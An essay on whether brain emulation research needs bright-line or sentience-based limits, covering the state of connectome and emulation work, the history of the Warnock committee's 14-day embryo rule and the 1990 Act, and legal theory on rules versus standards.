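# Fixed limits and sentience thresholds as gates for brain emulation research

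## Research gates, brain emulation and sentience

Some research could create a being that can suffer. Scientists keep human embryos alive in the laboratory, grow small pieces of brain-like tissue from stem cells, and have begun to build computer models of whole animal brains. Somebody has to decide how far each kind of work may go. A *research gate* is a point that a project may not pass without permission, or may not pass at all.

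A limit on research can be set as a bright line or as a sentience threshold. A *bright line* is a limit stated so that anyone can tell from plain records whether a project has crossed it. One example is the rule "stop at day 14", which embryo researchers in the UK and many other countries follow. It goes back to a British committee of inquiry that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the early 1980s. A technician can follow the rule with a calendar and a lab notebook, and an inspector who knows no embryology can check the notebook later. A *sentience threshold* puts the limit where, on some theory or body of evidence, feeling begins or becomes a realistic possibility. An example would be "stop when the subject could feel pain". To follow that rule, a lab needs the answer to a question on which specialists disagree.

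A limit based on an embryo's age has its own defect, because age is only a measurable proxy for whatever does matter, and it can be a poor one. A human embryo has no nerve cells at day 14, so if pain were the only concern, the 14-day rule would stop research far too early.

### Sentience, moral status and software

*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. It does not require language or much intelligence. A newborn baby can certainly feel pain, even though it cannot reason. Chess programs play better than any human, but almost no one believes they feel anything.

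A being has *moral status* when its interests count for its own sake, so that people can wrong it directly. Smashing a stranger's laptop wrongs only the stranger, but burning a stranger's dog wrongs the dog as well. On most accounts sentience is enough for moral status, because a being that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering. Whether sentience is also necessary is disputed, since many people give human embryos moral status from fertilisation for reasons unrelated to feeling.

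The argument that software could feel pain starts from what neurons do. They receive signals, change their state and pass signals on, and pain arises somewhere in that activity. If a computer reproduced the activity in the same causal pattern, down to whatever level of detail matters, the copy would shrink from injury as the original did, and for the same internal reasons. Anyone who denies that the copy feels pain must then hold that pain depends on the biological material itself, and not only on what the material does.

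Some philosophers deny or doubt that a computer copy of a brain would feel anything. John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated pain to hurt. Others tie feeling to a living body that has to keep itself going, or to the physical layout of the hardware. The dispute is open, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle it, since both sides can predict the same behaviour from the copy.

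A gate on brain emulation research can make sense even before anyone has settled whether emulations are sentient. If there is a realistic chance that a running emulation of a mouse brain feels pain, a lab takes a moral risk by simulating an injury to it. Software makes that risk easy to multiply, because the lab can save the emulation just before the injury and run it from that point ten thousand times.

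### The steps of an emulation project

*Whole-brain emulation* means a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The most thorough recent survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Under the report's definition, a "whole brain" model must also contain at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

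A brain emulation project usually begins with a living animal. Researchers record as much of its neural activity as they can, because they cannot tell from a wiring diagram alone how strongly or how fast the neurons respond. Then they kill the animal, fix its brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. The animal may well have been sentient, but scanning its brain does not create a new sentient being.

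The next step is to produce the *connectome*, the map of the neurons and the connections between them. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, which is slow work. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the result is essentially a very large table, in which each entry gives the number of synapses (the junctions where signals pass) from one neuron to another. Such a table is very unlikely to feel pain, because nothing happens in it.

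The modellers then have to make the neurons do something. A common and very simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the charge it has gathered, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In a 2024 model of the fly brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues set the strength of each connection by a formula that fits on one line:

strength = W × (number of synapses) × (+1 if the sending neuron excites, −1 if it inhibits)

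W is one constant for the whole brain. The team adjusted it until strong stimulation of the fly's sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. All other parameters came from the connectome or from earlier measurements, and every neuron had the same electrical properties. Real neurons differ in these properties, and real synapses differ in strength and delay. Mineault points out that the connectome doesn't record these differences.

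More ambitious teams fit the missing parameters by running the model, comparing its activity with recordings from the animal, changing the parameters and running it again. If a running brain model can be a subject at all, the first subject might exist during fitting, in one of thousands of trial runs that nobody regards as the finished emulation. A gate that applied only to "the first run of a completed emulation" could therefore come too late.

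Full operation is the more obvious candidate. The network's state changes from moment to moment roughly as the brain's did, which is enough for feeling if feeling lies in the pattern of activity. The last step joins the model to a body, either a robot or a body simulated in a physics engine. The body's sensors feed the model, the model's motor neurons move the limbs, and the movement changes what the sensors pick up. If only an embodied creature can feel, this is the earliest point at which a subject could exist.

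### What exists in December 2026

The figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues and describe the field in autumn 2025, except for the fly row, which also includes work from 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map | Largest or most complete running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system, roughly ten datasets | 136 neurons in a simulated body |
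| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 in the brain, 166,700 with the nerve cord | Complete for both | All mapped neurons, in very simplified form |
| Zebrafish (larva) | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Single circuits, the best mapped with about 3,000 neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
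| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with statistical wiring |

The worm is the best example of how a wiring map can fall short of a working model. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but forty years later no one has emulated it. The most advanced attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a 2024 model called BAAIWorm, covers fewer than half of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards food. Researchers mostly lack knowledge of how the neurons behave, and no team has recorded more than about half of them at once. The worm also relies on more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, which act outside the wiring, and none of the simulations includes them. In addition, biologists pieced the 1986 map together from several animals, and later work found that 40 to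 50% of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to the next.

The field has moved fastest on flies. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of one adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu's team built its model on that map and checked 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, against experiments on real flies. The model got 91% of them right. That is impressive for a model with one free constant, but it is still very different from a fly's brain. Its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active, and the model leaves out most of the chemical signalling.

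In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of the same 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly cannot form memories because the model's connections cannot change with experience. Nexithon also reports "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. That figure appears to come from Shiu's earlier tests, which involved no body, so it probably isn't evidence about the walking.

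On 3 September, Google and the Janelia research campus announced a map of one male fruit fly's central nervous system, from the brain down to the nerves that drive the legs and wings (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). An earlier version had been public since 2025. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), reports that the project took ten years, including 44 person-years of manual correction. It also reports that two days after publication a graduate student, Evan Smith, had the map steering a fly in the game Minecraft, with help only from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Dozens of similar projects followed. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby version that runs all 166,700 neurons somewhat faster than real time on a home computer with an ordinary gaming graphics card, using a webcam for eyes and a small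 walking machine for legs.

Most of these demonstrations show less than they appear to. Mineault examined those with available code and found that few ran a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. The fly that appeared to play a virtual-reality rhythm game had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible trained program added on top of the connectome was mainly responsible for the results.

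In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) tested this worry by connecting the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. The body's sensors fed the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly. A worm has no legs, and its nervous system contains no information about how to walk, so the lifelike gait was no evidence that the model captured either animal. This complicates any gate that relies on behaviour, since training can make a simulated animal move in a lifelike way whatever is happening in its brain model.

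Mineault says flatly that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks sentience unlikely, but admits to "a nagging feeling of wrongness" at the sight of the demos. Mineault's technical points are strong evidence that the demos are poor copies of flies, but weaker evidence that they feel nothing, because a poor copy might in principle still feel something. How likely that is depends on which theory of consciousness is right and on whether real flies feel anything, which is unsettled.

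The zebrafish may be the next important animal for brain emulation research. It is a vertebrate with a transparent larva, and researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva's brain at about one image per second. They then imaged the wiring of the same fish. In autumn 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome to be finished in about a year. Modellers would then have both the structure and the activity of a single vertebrate brain, which is the data they most lack.

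Cost becomes a major obstacle with the mouse. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost a further $7–21 billion. The second figure is already becoming outdated, because better automation and faster microscopes have cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 in the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. Recording neural activity is the harder obstacle, since light does not penetrate far enough into a mouse's brain to show every neuron at work. Modellers will have to infer much of the activity from the brain's structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

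The largest simulation of a human brain and the best map of human brain wiring are almost unrelated. The map covers a tiny piece of cortex removed during an epilepsy operation. It contains about 16,000 cells, of which people had fully checked 104 at its first release. The simulation, the Digital Twin Brain, has as many neurons as a human brain and runs between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Its builders drew the connections statistically from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, far too coarse to show a single cell, so its wiring does not match any particular person's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a real human emulation "likely a few decades away", though it may come sooner if AI keeps speeding up the tracing of brain wiring.

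In these cases, a model's size does not indicate whether it copies an individual brain. The Digital Twin Brain would exceed almost any limit on neuron count although it copies no particular person, while the fly models, which copy one animal's wiring neuron by neuron, would fall below the same limit. Access has also widened. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation. A year later, anyone with a decent home computer could download and run a model of a fly's nervous system.

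A gate for brain emulation research could be a fixed limit, a sentience threshold or a combination of the two. It also needs a criterion, such as the number of neurons, the species, the fidelity of the copy or signs of feeling in the copy. Embryo research eventually reached its 14-day limit, so it would be wise to settle in advance what happens when brain emulation reaches its own limit, and who decides whether to move it.

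## How the Warnock committee chose fourteen days

The figure of 14 days is older than the Warnock committee. In the late 1970s the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm in a laboratory dish, until its Ethics Advisory Board, a panel of doctors, lawyers, ethicists and others, had judged whether it was ethically acceptable. The board reported its conclusions in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (May 1979). It held that a human embryo deserves "profound respect", though not necessarily the full rights of a person, and accepted IVF research under certain conditions. One was that no lab should keep an embryo alive past the stage at which implantation in the womb is normally complete, which the board put at 14 days after fertilisation. In its discussion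 of that condition, the board did not explain why it had chosen this stage.

The panel had also heard arguments for a criterion based on sentience. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz proposed that a fetus gains protection once it has a capacity for "even primitive sentience". The Ethics Advisory Board estimated that protection would begin at about eight to ten weeks if this meant responding to touch and other stimuli, but Gorovitz wanted a much earlier limit, close to when cells begin to specialise. The biologist Clifford Grobstein focused on the prospect of developing sentience, and the board noted that this could lead to opposite results. An early embryo has that prospect if a doctor could place it in a womb, but not if it has to stay in a dish, because nobody at the time could grow one there past the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms in the first week.

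### The meeting of 9 November 1983

Britain had no law on embryos outside the body in July 1978, when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born there. Four years later the government set up a committee of inquiry with sixteen members, including doctors, lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, reports that nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field sent the committee evidence, as did 695 members of the public. She found no consensus among the submissions she examined on the status of the embryo.

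Warnock's job as chair was to find recommendations that most of the committee's members would sign and that Parliament might one day pass. She relied for the biology on Anne McLaren, who directed a Medical Research Council unit on mammalian development. In 1958 McLaren and a colleague had grown mouse embryos in a dish, transferred them to female mice and seen some of the offspring reach adulthood. McLaren taught the other members how an embryo develops and wrote the part of the final report that describes it.

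In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) reconstructed the committee's decision from government files she found in 2016. On 9 November 1983, all but one of the members met in London and spent the whole day discussing embryo experiments. They began with a tally of letters from the public. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and another 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos. The committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, had written in an October memo that Warnock had no objection to such experiments at any stage. But Croft thought Warnock recognised that public feeling called for controls, and probably for a cut-off point.

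The briefing papers listed three candidates for that point: the start of implantation at five to six days, its end at eleven to twelve days, and fourteen days. Officials warned in the papers that people who proposed cut-offs tended to choose them for practical reasons, such as how long a lab could keep an embryo alive, and that a breakthrough in technology could overturn such a limit. If the limit was to outlast the technology of 1983, members needed to base it on a difference in the embryo itself.

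A two-page annex supplied a biological basis for the limit. Most of the cells in a very early embryo form the placenta and membranes. Only a small plate of cells, the embryonic disc, develops into the fetus, and the officials called this part the "embryo proper". The last four of the annex's twelve drawings showed the disc forming. Franklin thinks the annex was based on a discussion paper by McLaren, "Where to Draw the Line?", which nobody has been able to find. That is a reasonable inference, since McLaren published an article with the same title and a very similar argument in 1984. However, the handwriting on the drawings is not McLaren's, and their source remains unknown.

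Franklin's abstract places the key decision at this meeting, but the documents she quotes support a weaker claim. Two days later, Croft wrote to the Home Office that members had not yet settled the cut-off, though she expected it to be much earlier than the 20 days its chief inspector had suggested. The committee settled on 14 days at its next meeting, on 8 December. According to the minutes, some members proposed that number because they believed scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. By day 14, an embryo in the womb would have finished implanting, and the *primitive streak*, a band of cells that appears in the embryonic disc, would just have begun to form. The committee agreed on the words "Not beyond the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation", and decided to mention the streak as well. The first version of the British limit therefore combined a number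 of days with two stages of development.

### From no decisive stage to day 14

The committee published its conclusions in July 1984 as the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984). It argued for the limit in paragraphs 11.19 to 11.22.

In paragraph 11.19 the committee denied that biology could settle where the limit should fall. Development is continuous, and an embryo that misses any stage, or goes through it at the wrong time, will develop no further. No stage is more important than the rest, so none marks the point after which a lab should not keep an embryo alive. The committee still wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". On this argument, the limit had to be precise to reassure the public, not because of any fact about the embryo.

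In paragraph 11.20, the committee described what it called the strictly utilitarian view, that the ethics of an experiment depend on the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, an embryo that cannot feel pain adds nothing to the harms, so research on it may continue until it can. The committee identified two limits that someone with this view might choose. One was the first identifiable beginning of the central nervous system, which it dated to day 22 or 23, when the neural tube (the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord) begins to close. The other was when the nervous system starts to function. Nobody knew when that was, although most people thought it came considerably later in pregnancy. Supporters of either limit proposed subtracting a few days to rule out any possibility of the embryo feeling anything.

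In the anatomical version, "the first beginnings of the nervous system" could mean day 17 or day 22. In McLaren's account of development, a groove that precedes the neural tube appears by day 17, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists counted early neural development from that day. Reaching either stage does not show that an embryo can feel pain. Nervous function is closer to what a utilitarian cares about, but the date it begins is unknown, so a limit set a few days earlier cannot be dated either.

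In paragraph 11.21 the committee listed what other bodies had proposed, and in 11.22 it announced its own choice. The table lists all the options in order of time.

| Proposed limit | Day after fertilisation | Who proposed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of implantation | about 6 | Some groups that sent evidence | None recorded; until then the embryo floats free |
| End of implantation | 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians and others | None recorded; by then the embryo is embedded in the womb lining |
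| Fourteen days | 14 | British Medical Association | None recorded |
| Fourteen days | 14 | The committee | Just before the primitive streak, where "individual development" begins |
| Early neural development | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | The nervous system starts to form |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23, less a few days | Supporters of the utilitarian view | No possibility of pain |
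| Nervous system begins to function | Unknown, less a few days | Supporters of the utilitarian view | No possibility of pain |

The Warnock committee began from the objection that every embryo is a potential human being. It took the primitive streak, which most authorities dated to about day 15, as "one reference point" in the development of an individual. A limit near that day also suited those who favoured stopping at the end of implantation. The committee wanted research to stop a little before the streak appeared, so it chose 14 days, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen. It recommended making it a crime to exceed the limit.

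The streak matters to individuality because it marks the last stage at which identical twins can arise, when two streaks sometimes form in one embryonic disc. Croft explained in 2008 that until the streak appears, an embryo might turn out to be one individual, two or none, so it is hard to say that a particular person is already there. She recalled that this argument persuaded most of the committee. Its weakness is that something that could divide may still be one thing until it does, just as a flatworm that would survive being cut in half is a single flatworm before the cut. Croft herself called the justification for 14 days "a bit tortuous", and said there "isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special".

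### Why the committee did not use pain

The committee noted that nobody could date the start of nervous function, but it printed no other argument against a limit based on pain. Its chair gave two a year later, in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock, 1985). Her example of the utilitarian view was Robert Edwards, one of the scientists who developed IVF. He thought embryo research plainly right as long as the embryos felt nothing. She replied that the research destroys the embryo, and that destruction is a harm if anything is. Anyone who says no harm results has to say that the embryo doesn't count at all, and then its inability to feel pain plays no part in the argument.

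Warnock also argued that if the only rule were that embryos must not feel pain, a scientist could anaesthetise them and keep them alive for weeks, well past the point where sensation begins. She thought no one would find this tolerable. A consistent utilitarian might well tolerate it, so the example works better as a test of whether someone cares only about pain than as a refutation of that view. It shows that the committee had moral as well as practical reasons for looking beyond sentience. Only the practical reasons carry over easily to brain emulation, where many people worry mainly that the subject might suffer.

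Hammond-Browning describes the committee's general approach as utilitarian, which fits its decision to allow research. Warnock defended that decision partly by citing the benefits to infertile couples and to people at risk of inherited disease. But she wrote that the 14-day judgement was "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive", and perhaps sentimental. In its first days an embryo is only a few cells, and its connection with any future baby seemed to her extremely remote. Most of the committee felt that destroying it then was not morally significant, though they did not claim to have discovered the day on which that changed.

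### The seven dissenters

Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research, but none of them argued for a different number of days.

Three committee members rejected all experiments on human embryos: the social workers Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker, and John Marshall, a professor of clinical neurology. They held that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a human person and then deliberately destroy it. This was wrong, in their view, whenever the embryo becomes a person, so no time limit could make the research acceptable, whether it was based on the primitive streak or on the first possibility of pain. They predicted that doctors would collect more eggs than a patient needed until "spare" embryos became a euphemism, and that "limitations on the time and type of research would be eroded". They noted that even before the report appeared, people were asking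 for research beyond day 14.

Warnock answered the argument from potential in her 1985 article. An embryo will become a person only if someone places it in a womb, and an egg too may become a person if certain conditions are met. Nobody thinks there is a duty to supply those conditions for every egg. The dissenters had anticipated this reply, writing that an egg left to itself will not develop even in the most favourable environment, whereas an embryo will. More embryology would not have resolved the disagreement, which is about whether a womb is only a suitable place for something already on its way to being a person, or one of the things still missing.

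The other four dissenters were Scott Baker, a barrister and part-time judge; A. O. Dyson, a theologian; N. Edwards, who chaired a health authority; and Wendy Greengross, a family doctor. They accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed using embryos that scientists had made for research or produced during other experiments. The committee had agreed that human embryos have a special status, and these members could not reconcile that with creating an embryo that had no chance of being born. They also feared that creating embryos deliberately would make their use increasingly routine. Those who disagreed pointed out that neither kind of embryo would ever reach a womb, and that nobody can study fertilisation without sometimes producing an embryo. Leftover embryos also tend to be weaker, because doctors transfer the best ones to the patient.

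That left nine members who supported research up to day 14 on embryos of any origin, and thirteen who supported it on leftover ones.

### A number that anyone can count

In a 2008 interview that Franklin quotes, Warnock said that the committee "desperately needed" something that people could count off on a calendar. This reason had little to do with twins or implantation. A limit based on a stage of development would have been open to dispute. Another scientist might find a stage that seemed more important, or a lab that had kept an embryo too long might say that it was "a late developing embryo" and had not reached the forbidden stage.

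In 2017, Warnock explained how the second problem could have arisen in court. If the law had named a stage of development, a researcher accused of breaking it could have argued that the embryo was developing unusually slowly. Investigators would have had to examine each such case separately, which would have required considerable expertise. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, "and everyone can keep and examine records." She told BioNews, a British newsletter on fertility and genetics, that a limit described as a stage "would not have worked", and that the proposals got through Parliament only because of the 14-day cut-off.

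These accounts date from 24 years or more after the report, and people tend to remember their past decisions as tidier than they were. The 1984 report does not mention slow development, and the wording of December 1983 named the end of implantation alongside the number. Still, there is earlier evidence that the committee considered enforcement. The committee recommended that applicants for a research licence state how many days they would keep the embryos and which records inspectors could see. In her 1985 article Warnock wrote that proposals were no good if nobody could enforce them, and that the law "must be definite and unambiguous". It seems likely that the need for a countable limit was part of the original reasoning but became the main justification only later.

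In the 2017 article, Warnock advised against moving the limit for the time being but accepted that the charge of arbitrariness was "partly justified". The committee had chosen 14 days knowing that the embryo soon afterwards begins to develop more quickly towards a fetus with a spinal cord and central nervous system. But she conceded that the number could have been slightly different. The proposals from 1984 support her, since their definite dates run from about day 6 to day 23 and nothing in the biology made 14 better than 13 or 15. The choice of a number within that range was arbitrary in a way that the decision to set one was not, because, as Warnock noted, a workable law needed the number to be the same in every case.

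### Section 3 of the 1990 Act

The recommendations nearly failed. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell to stop experiments on IVF embryos. The bill never became law, and over the next five years scientists won over many politicians while the religious opposition became divided. During those years the lawyer Margaret Brazier urged Parliament to recognise 14 days as a compromise, and said it would be unfortunate if nobody was comfortable with it. In 1990 Parliament had to either ban embryo research or allow it within limits, and it chose to allow it.

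Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* sets out the "14-day rule", starting with a biological limit. Under section 3(3)(a), a licence cannot authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak". On its own, that would be the kind of limit Warnock feared. Section 3(4) adds a *deeming clause*, which treats a fact as established once a simpler condition is met. For the purposes of the ban, the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" no later than the end of 14 days, beginning with the day on which the lab mixes egg and sperm and not counting time in storage.

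Suppose a lab mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March. That is day 1, so the fourteen-day period ends at midnight on 14 March. On 15 March one embryo is still alive, but it has developed slowly and a microscope shows no streak. The law still treats the streak as having appeared by the previous midnight. No licence can cover the embryo on 15 March, and section 3(1) forbids anyone to keep an embryo without a licence, so the lab has broken the law. To show this, an inspector needs the date of mixing, proof that the embryo was alive on 15 March and a record that it was never frozen. Expert testimony that the streak had not formed would make no difference, even if true. If the lab had frozen the embryo for ten days during the period, the period would have ended on 24 March.

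The clause says "not later than", so the ban can start before the 14-day limit but not after it. If an embryo develops quickly and its streak appears on day 13, the ban applies from day 13. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates this research in the UK, accordingly describes the limit as 14 days or the appearance of the streak, if earlier. When a streak appears early, the inspector could not rely on the calendar alone, and someone would have to look at the embryo. Such cases should be rare, since the streak normally appears on day 14 or 15.

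Parliament has since changed when the count starts. Under the heading *Activities governed by the Act*, the current text says the 14 days run from the day on which "the process of creating the embryo began". This wording also works for a cloned embryo, which a lab can make without mixing egg and sperm. The ban and the 14-day limit have not changed since 1990.

In his introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), the legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery argues that the Act, strictly speaking, contains a "primitive streak rule", which the 14 days make precise. Members of Parliament could vote for the same limit while holding incompatible views about why the streak matters. He also thinks the limit kept sentience largely out of the debate. Some parliamentarians worried that sentient beings might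 become research subjects without their consent, but ministers could reply that no such research was being considered, because research would have to stop at 14 days. Parliament therefore never had to decide when a human embryo or fetus begins to feel.

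## What makes a limit enforceable, and what that costs

An inspector does not have to judge how far an embryo has developed, because Parliament fixed a date. Lawyers call this kind of provision a *rule*. The alternative is a *standard*, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which states an aim and leaves drivers, police and courts to work out what it requires on a given road. "Stop when the subject could feel pain" is a standard, at least until somebody decides in advance which measurements will count as evidence of pain.

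Rules tend to be more *administrable* than standards, meaning that they are easier to apply, more predictable, and harder to dispute or evade. But an official who applies a rule ignores most of the facts of each case, and so gets some cases wrong. Much of the legal literature on rules is about when administrability is worth those errors.

### Deciding before or after

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from a standard, whose content a court or official sets afterwards. A ban on driving above 55 miles an hour and a ban on driving too fast might catch exactly the same drivers, but they differ in who has to work out which speed is too fast, and how many times.

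Rules usually cost more to write, since lawmakers have to study roads, cars and accidents before they can choose a number. A standard is cheap to write and expensive to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would say and every court has to hear evidence. The better choice therefore depends a good deal on how often the question comes up. In simplified form, a rule pays for itself when

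extra cost of writing the rule < number of decisions × saving per decision

If the research behind a rule takes 500 units of resources and the rule then saves 2 units on each decision, there is a net saving once the rule has been used for more than 250 decisions.

Kaplow also considered how people behave before any official gets involved. They are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Under a standard, a cautious lab may drop a harmless experiment for fear that a committee will later object, while a bolder lab goes ahead and prepares to defend its decision.

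If the only consideration were how often it would be applied, a standard might have been enough while brain emulation was a small specialist field. It looks less suitable now that hobbyists run fly models at home, since no committee could review every run. But lawmakers can only base a rule on what they know when they write it, and they now know very little about which systems can feel. Officials applying a standard in ten years could use the science available then.

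Kaplow separated the question of when a law's content is decided from the question of how detailed it is. A rule can be as complicated as its drafters like, provided they settle it in advance, although critics often call rules crude. A regulator could turn a sentience threshold into a rule by publishing a long checklist drawn from a theory of consciousness and refusing any project that scored too high.

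### A retirement age for pilots

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compared simple rules, standards and checklists, using the retirement of airline pilots as an example. Since 1959, US regulations had barred anyone aged 60 or over from flying a commercial airliner. Diver imagined a policymaker who wants pilots to stop when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. He wrote three versions of the rule, which the table sets beside invented equivalents for brain emulation.

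| Form | Pilots | Brain emulation (invented) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | No flying after the 60th birthday | No model above a set number of neurons | Grounds healthy pilots, stops harmless models |
| General standard | No flying if the pilot poses an unreasonable risk | No model that might feel pain | Readers disagree about what it means |
| Checklist | Tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and more | A list of features that a theory links to feeling | Slow and difficult to apply |

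Diver judged the versions by three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a settled meaning for the people who have to follow it, *accessible* if they can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if it produces the intended results. These qualities often conflict. For example, a law that bars anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from flying a plane would be perfectly transparent but unrelated to safety.

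He also suggested measuring these qualities by giving a sample of people hypothetical cases and asking them to apply the rule. How far they agreed would indicate the rule's transparency, and how long they took would indicate its accessibility. Comparing their answers with the ones the rulemaker wanted would measure its congruence. For a limit meant to protect sentient emulations, researchers could already measure transparency and accessibility, but they can't measure congruence because nobody yet knows which answers are correct.

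An obvious fix is to keep the number and allow exceptions. Diver considered an exception for especially fit pilots over 60 and found that it brought back the original problem. People would argue about what "reasonably healthy" means if that were the test. Requiring pilots to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes would be clear but have little to do with flying. A medically accurate exception would need the checklist again. Diver also warned that arbitrary rules attract constant demands for change. The age limit did attract them, and in 2007 Congress raised it to 65, where the same arguments apply to pilots of 66.

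Diver thought the best form depends on the situation. He expected transparency to matter most where people can easily hide what they are doing, as with overfishing or the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, and congruence to matter most where a mistake does great harm, as with the death penalty. Both conditions apply to brain emulation, because a lab can run a model on its own computers without outsiders knowing, and a mistake could cause severe pain in thousands of copies.

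One way to ease this conflict is to use a rule and a standard together. Diver observed that officials tend to write vaguer criteria for granting licences than for outright prohibitions, because a licensing decision is usually a prediction about something large and complicated. The scheme Warnock described in 1985 fits this pattern. Each embryo project would need its own licence, and the licensing body would judge whether the research was scientifically valid and whether it could use anything other than human embryos. The scheme would also prohibit research beyond the 14-day limit.

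### Why every rule gets some cases wrong

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave the general explanation in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Suppose a dog disturbs the customers in a restaurant, and the owner puts up a "No dogs" sign to prevent further disturbance. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it also keeps out harmless dogs, such as a guide dog that would have slept under the table. It is *under-inclusive* as well, because it allows other disturbances, such as a man shouting into his phone.

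Better drafting can reduce such errors but not remove them. The owner chose dogs as a proxy because they often cause trouble and are easy to recognise, but the proxy will sometimes be wrong because being a dog is not the same as causing trouble. If the owner waived the sign whenever a particular dog seemed quiet, the restaurant would be back to excluding whatever the owner thought disturbing, regardless of the sign. In Schauer's account, a rule only works as a rule if people follow it even in some cases where it does not serve its purpose.

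This is worth accepting because people who apply the purpose directly make mistakes too. They may be biased, tired, badly informed or under pressure from the person in front of them. Diver wrote that a more transparent rule may "substitute errors of misspecification for errors of misapplication". Misspecification means that a rulemaker chose a poor proxy, and misapplication means that an official misjudged a case under a good but vague standard. Neither kind of error is worse in principle, so the choice between a rule and a standard depends on how many errors each produces and how much harm they do.

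### How an arbitrary point can be a reasonable choice

People can fairly ask why they should respect a limit that could have been set slightly higher or lower. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, found that both supporters and opponents of embryo research objected in the 1980s that no morally important line separates a 13-day-old embryo from one that is 14 or 15 days old. The supporters concluded that research should continue for as long as labs could keep embryos alive, while the opponents concluded that it should not happen at all.

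Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguished two slippery-slope worries. The first is that starting will lead to a horrible result, for example that if the law allows research on very early embryos, the permitted period will grow until scientists are experimenting on well-developed ones. The second is that any stopping place seems arbitrary because every step is like the last, and this alone is supposed to count against starting.

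The worry that a limit is arbitrary depends on an old puzzle, which Jefferson sets out in *Slippery Slope Arguments*. If the first case is acceptable, and each acceptable case makes the next one acceptable, then the last case must be acceptable too. For embryos, the argument would run from day 1 to day 2 and eventually to the day before birth. The same reasoning would show that a man with a full head of hair is bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference. As Jefferson says, two categories can differ even if the boundary between them is vague. The vagueness only makes some decisions near the boundary a little arbitrary. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but that doesn't justify having no limit or setting it at 90.

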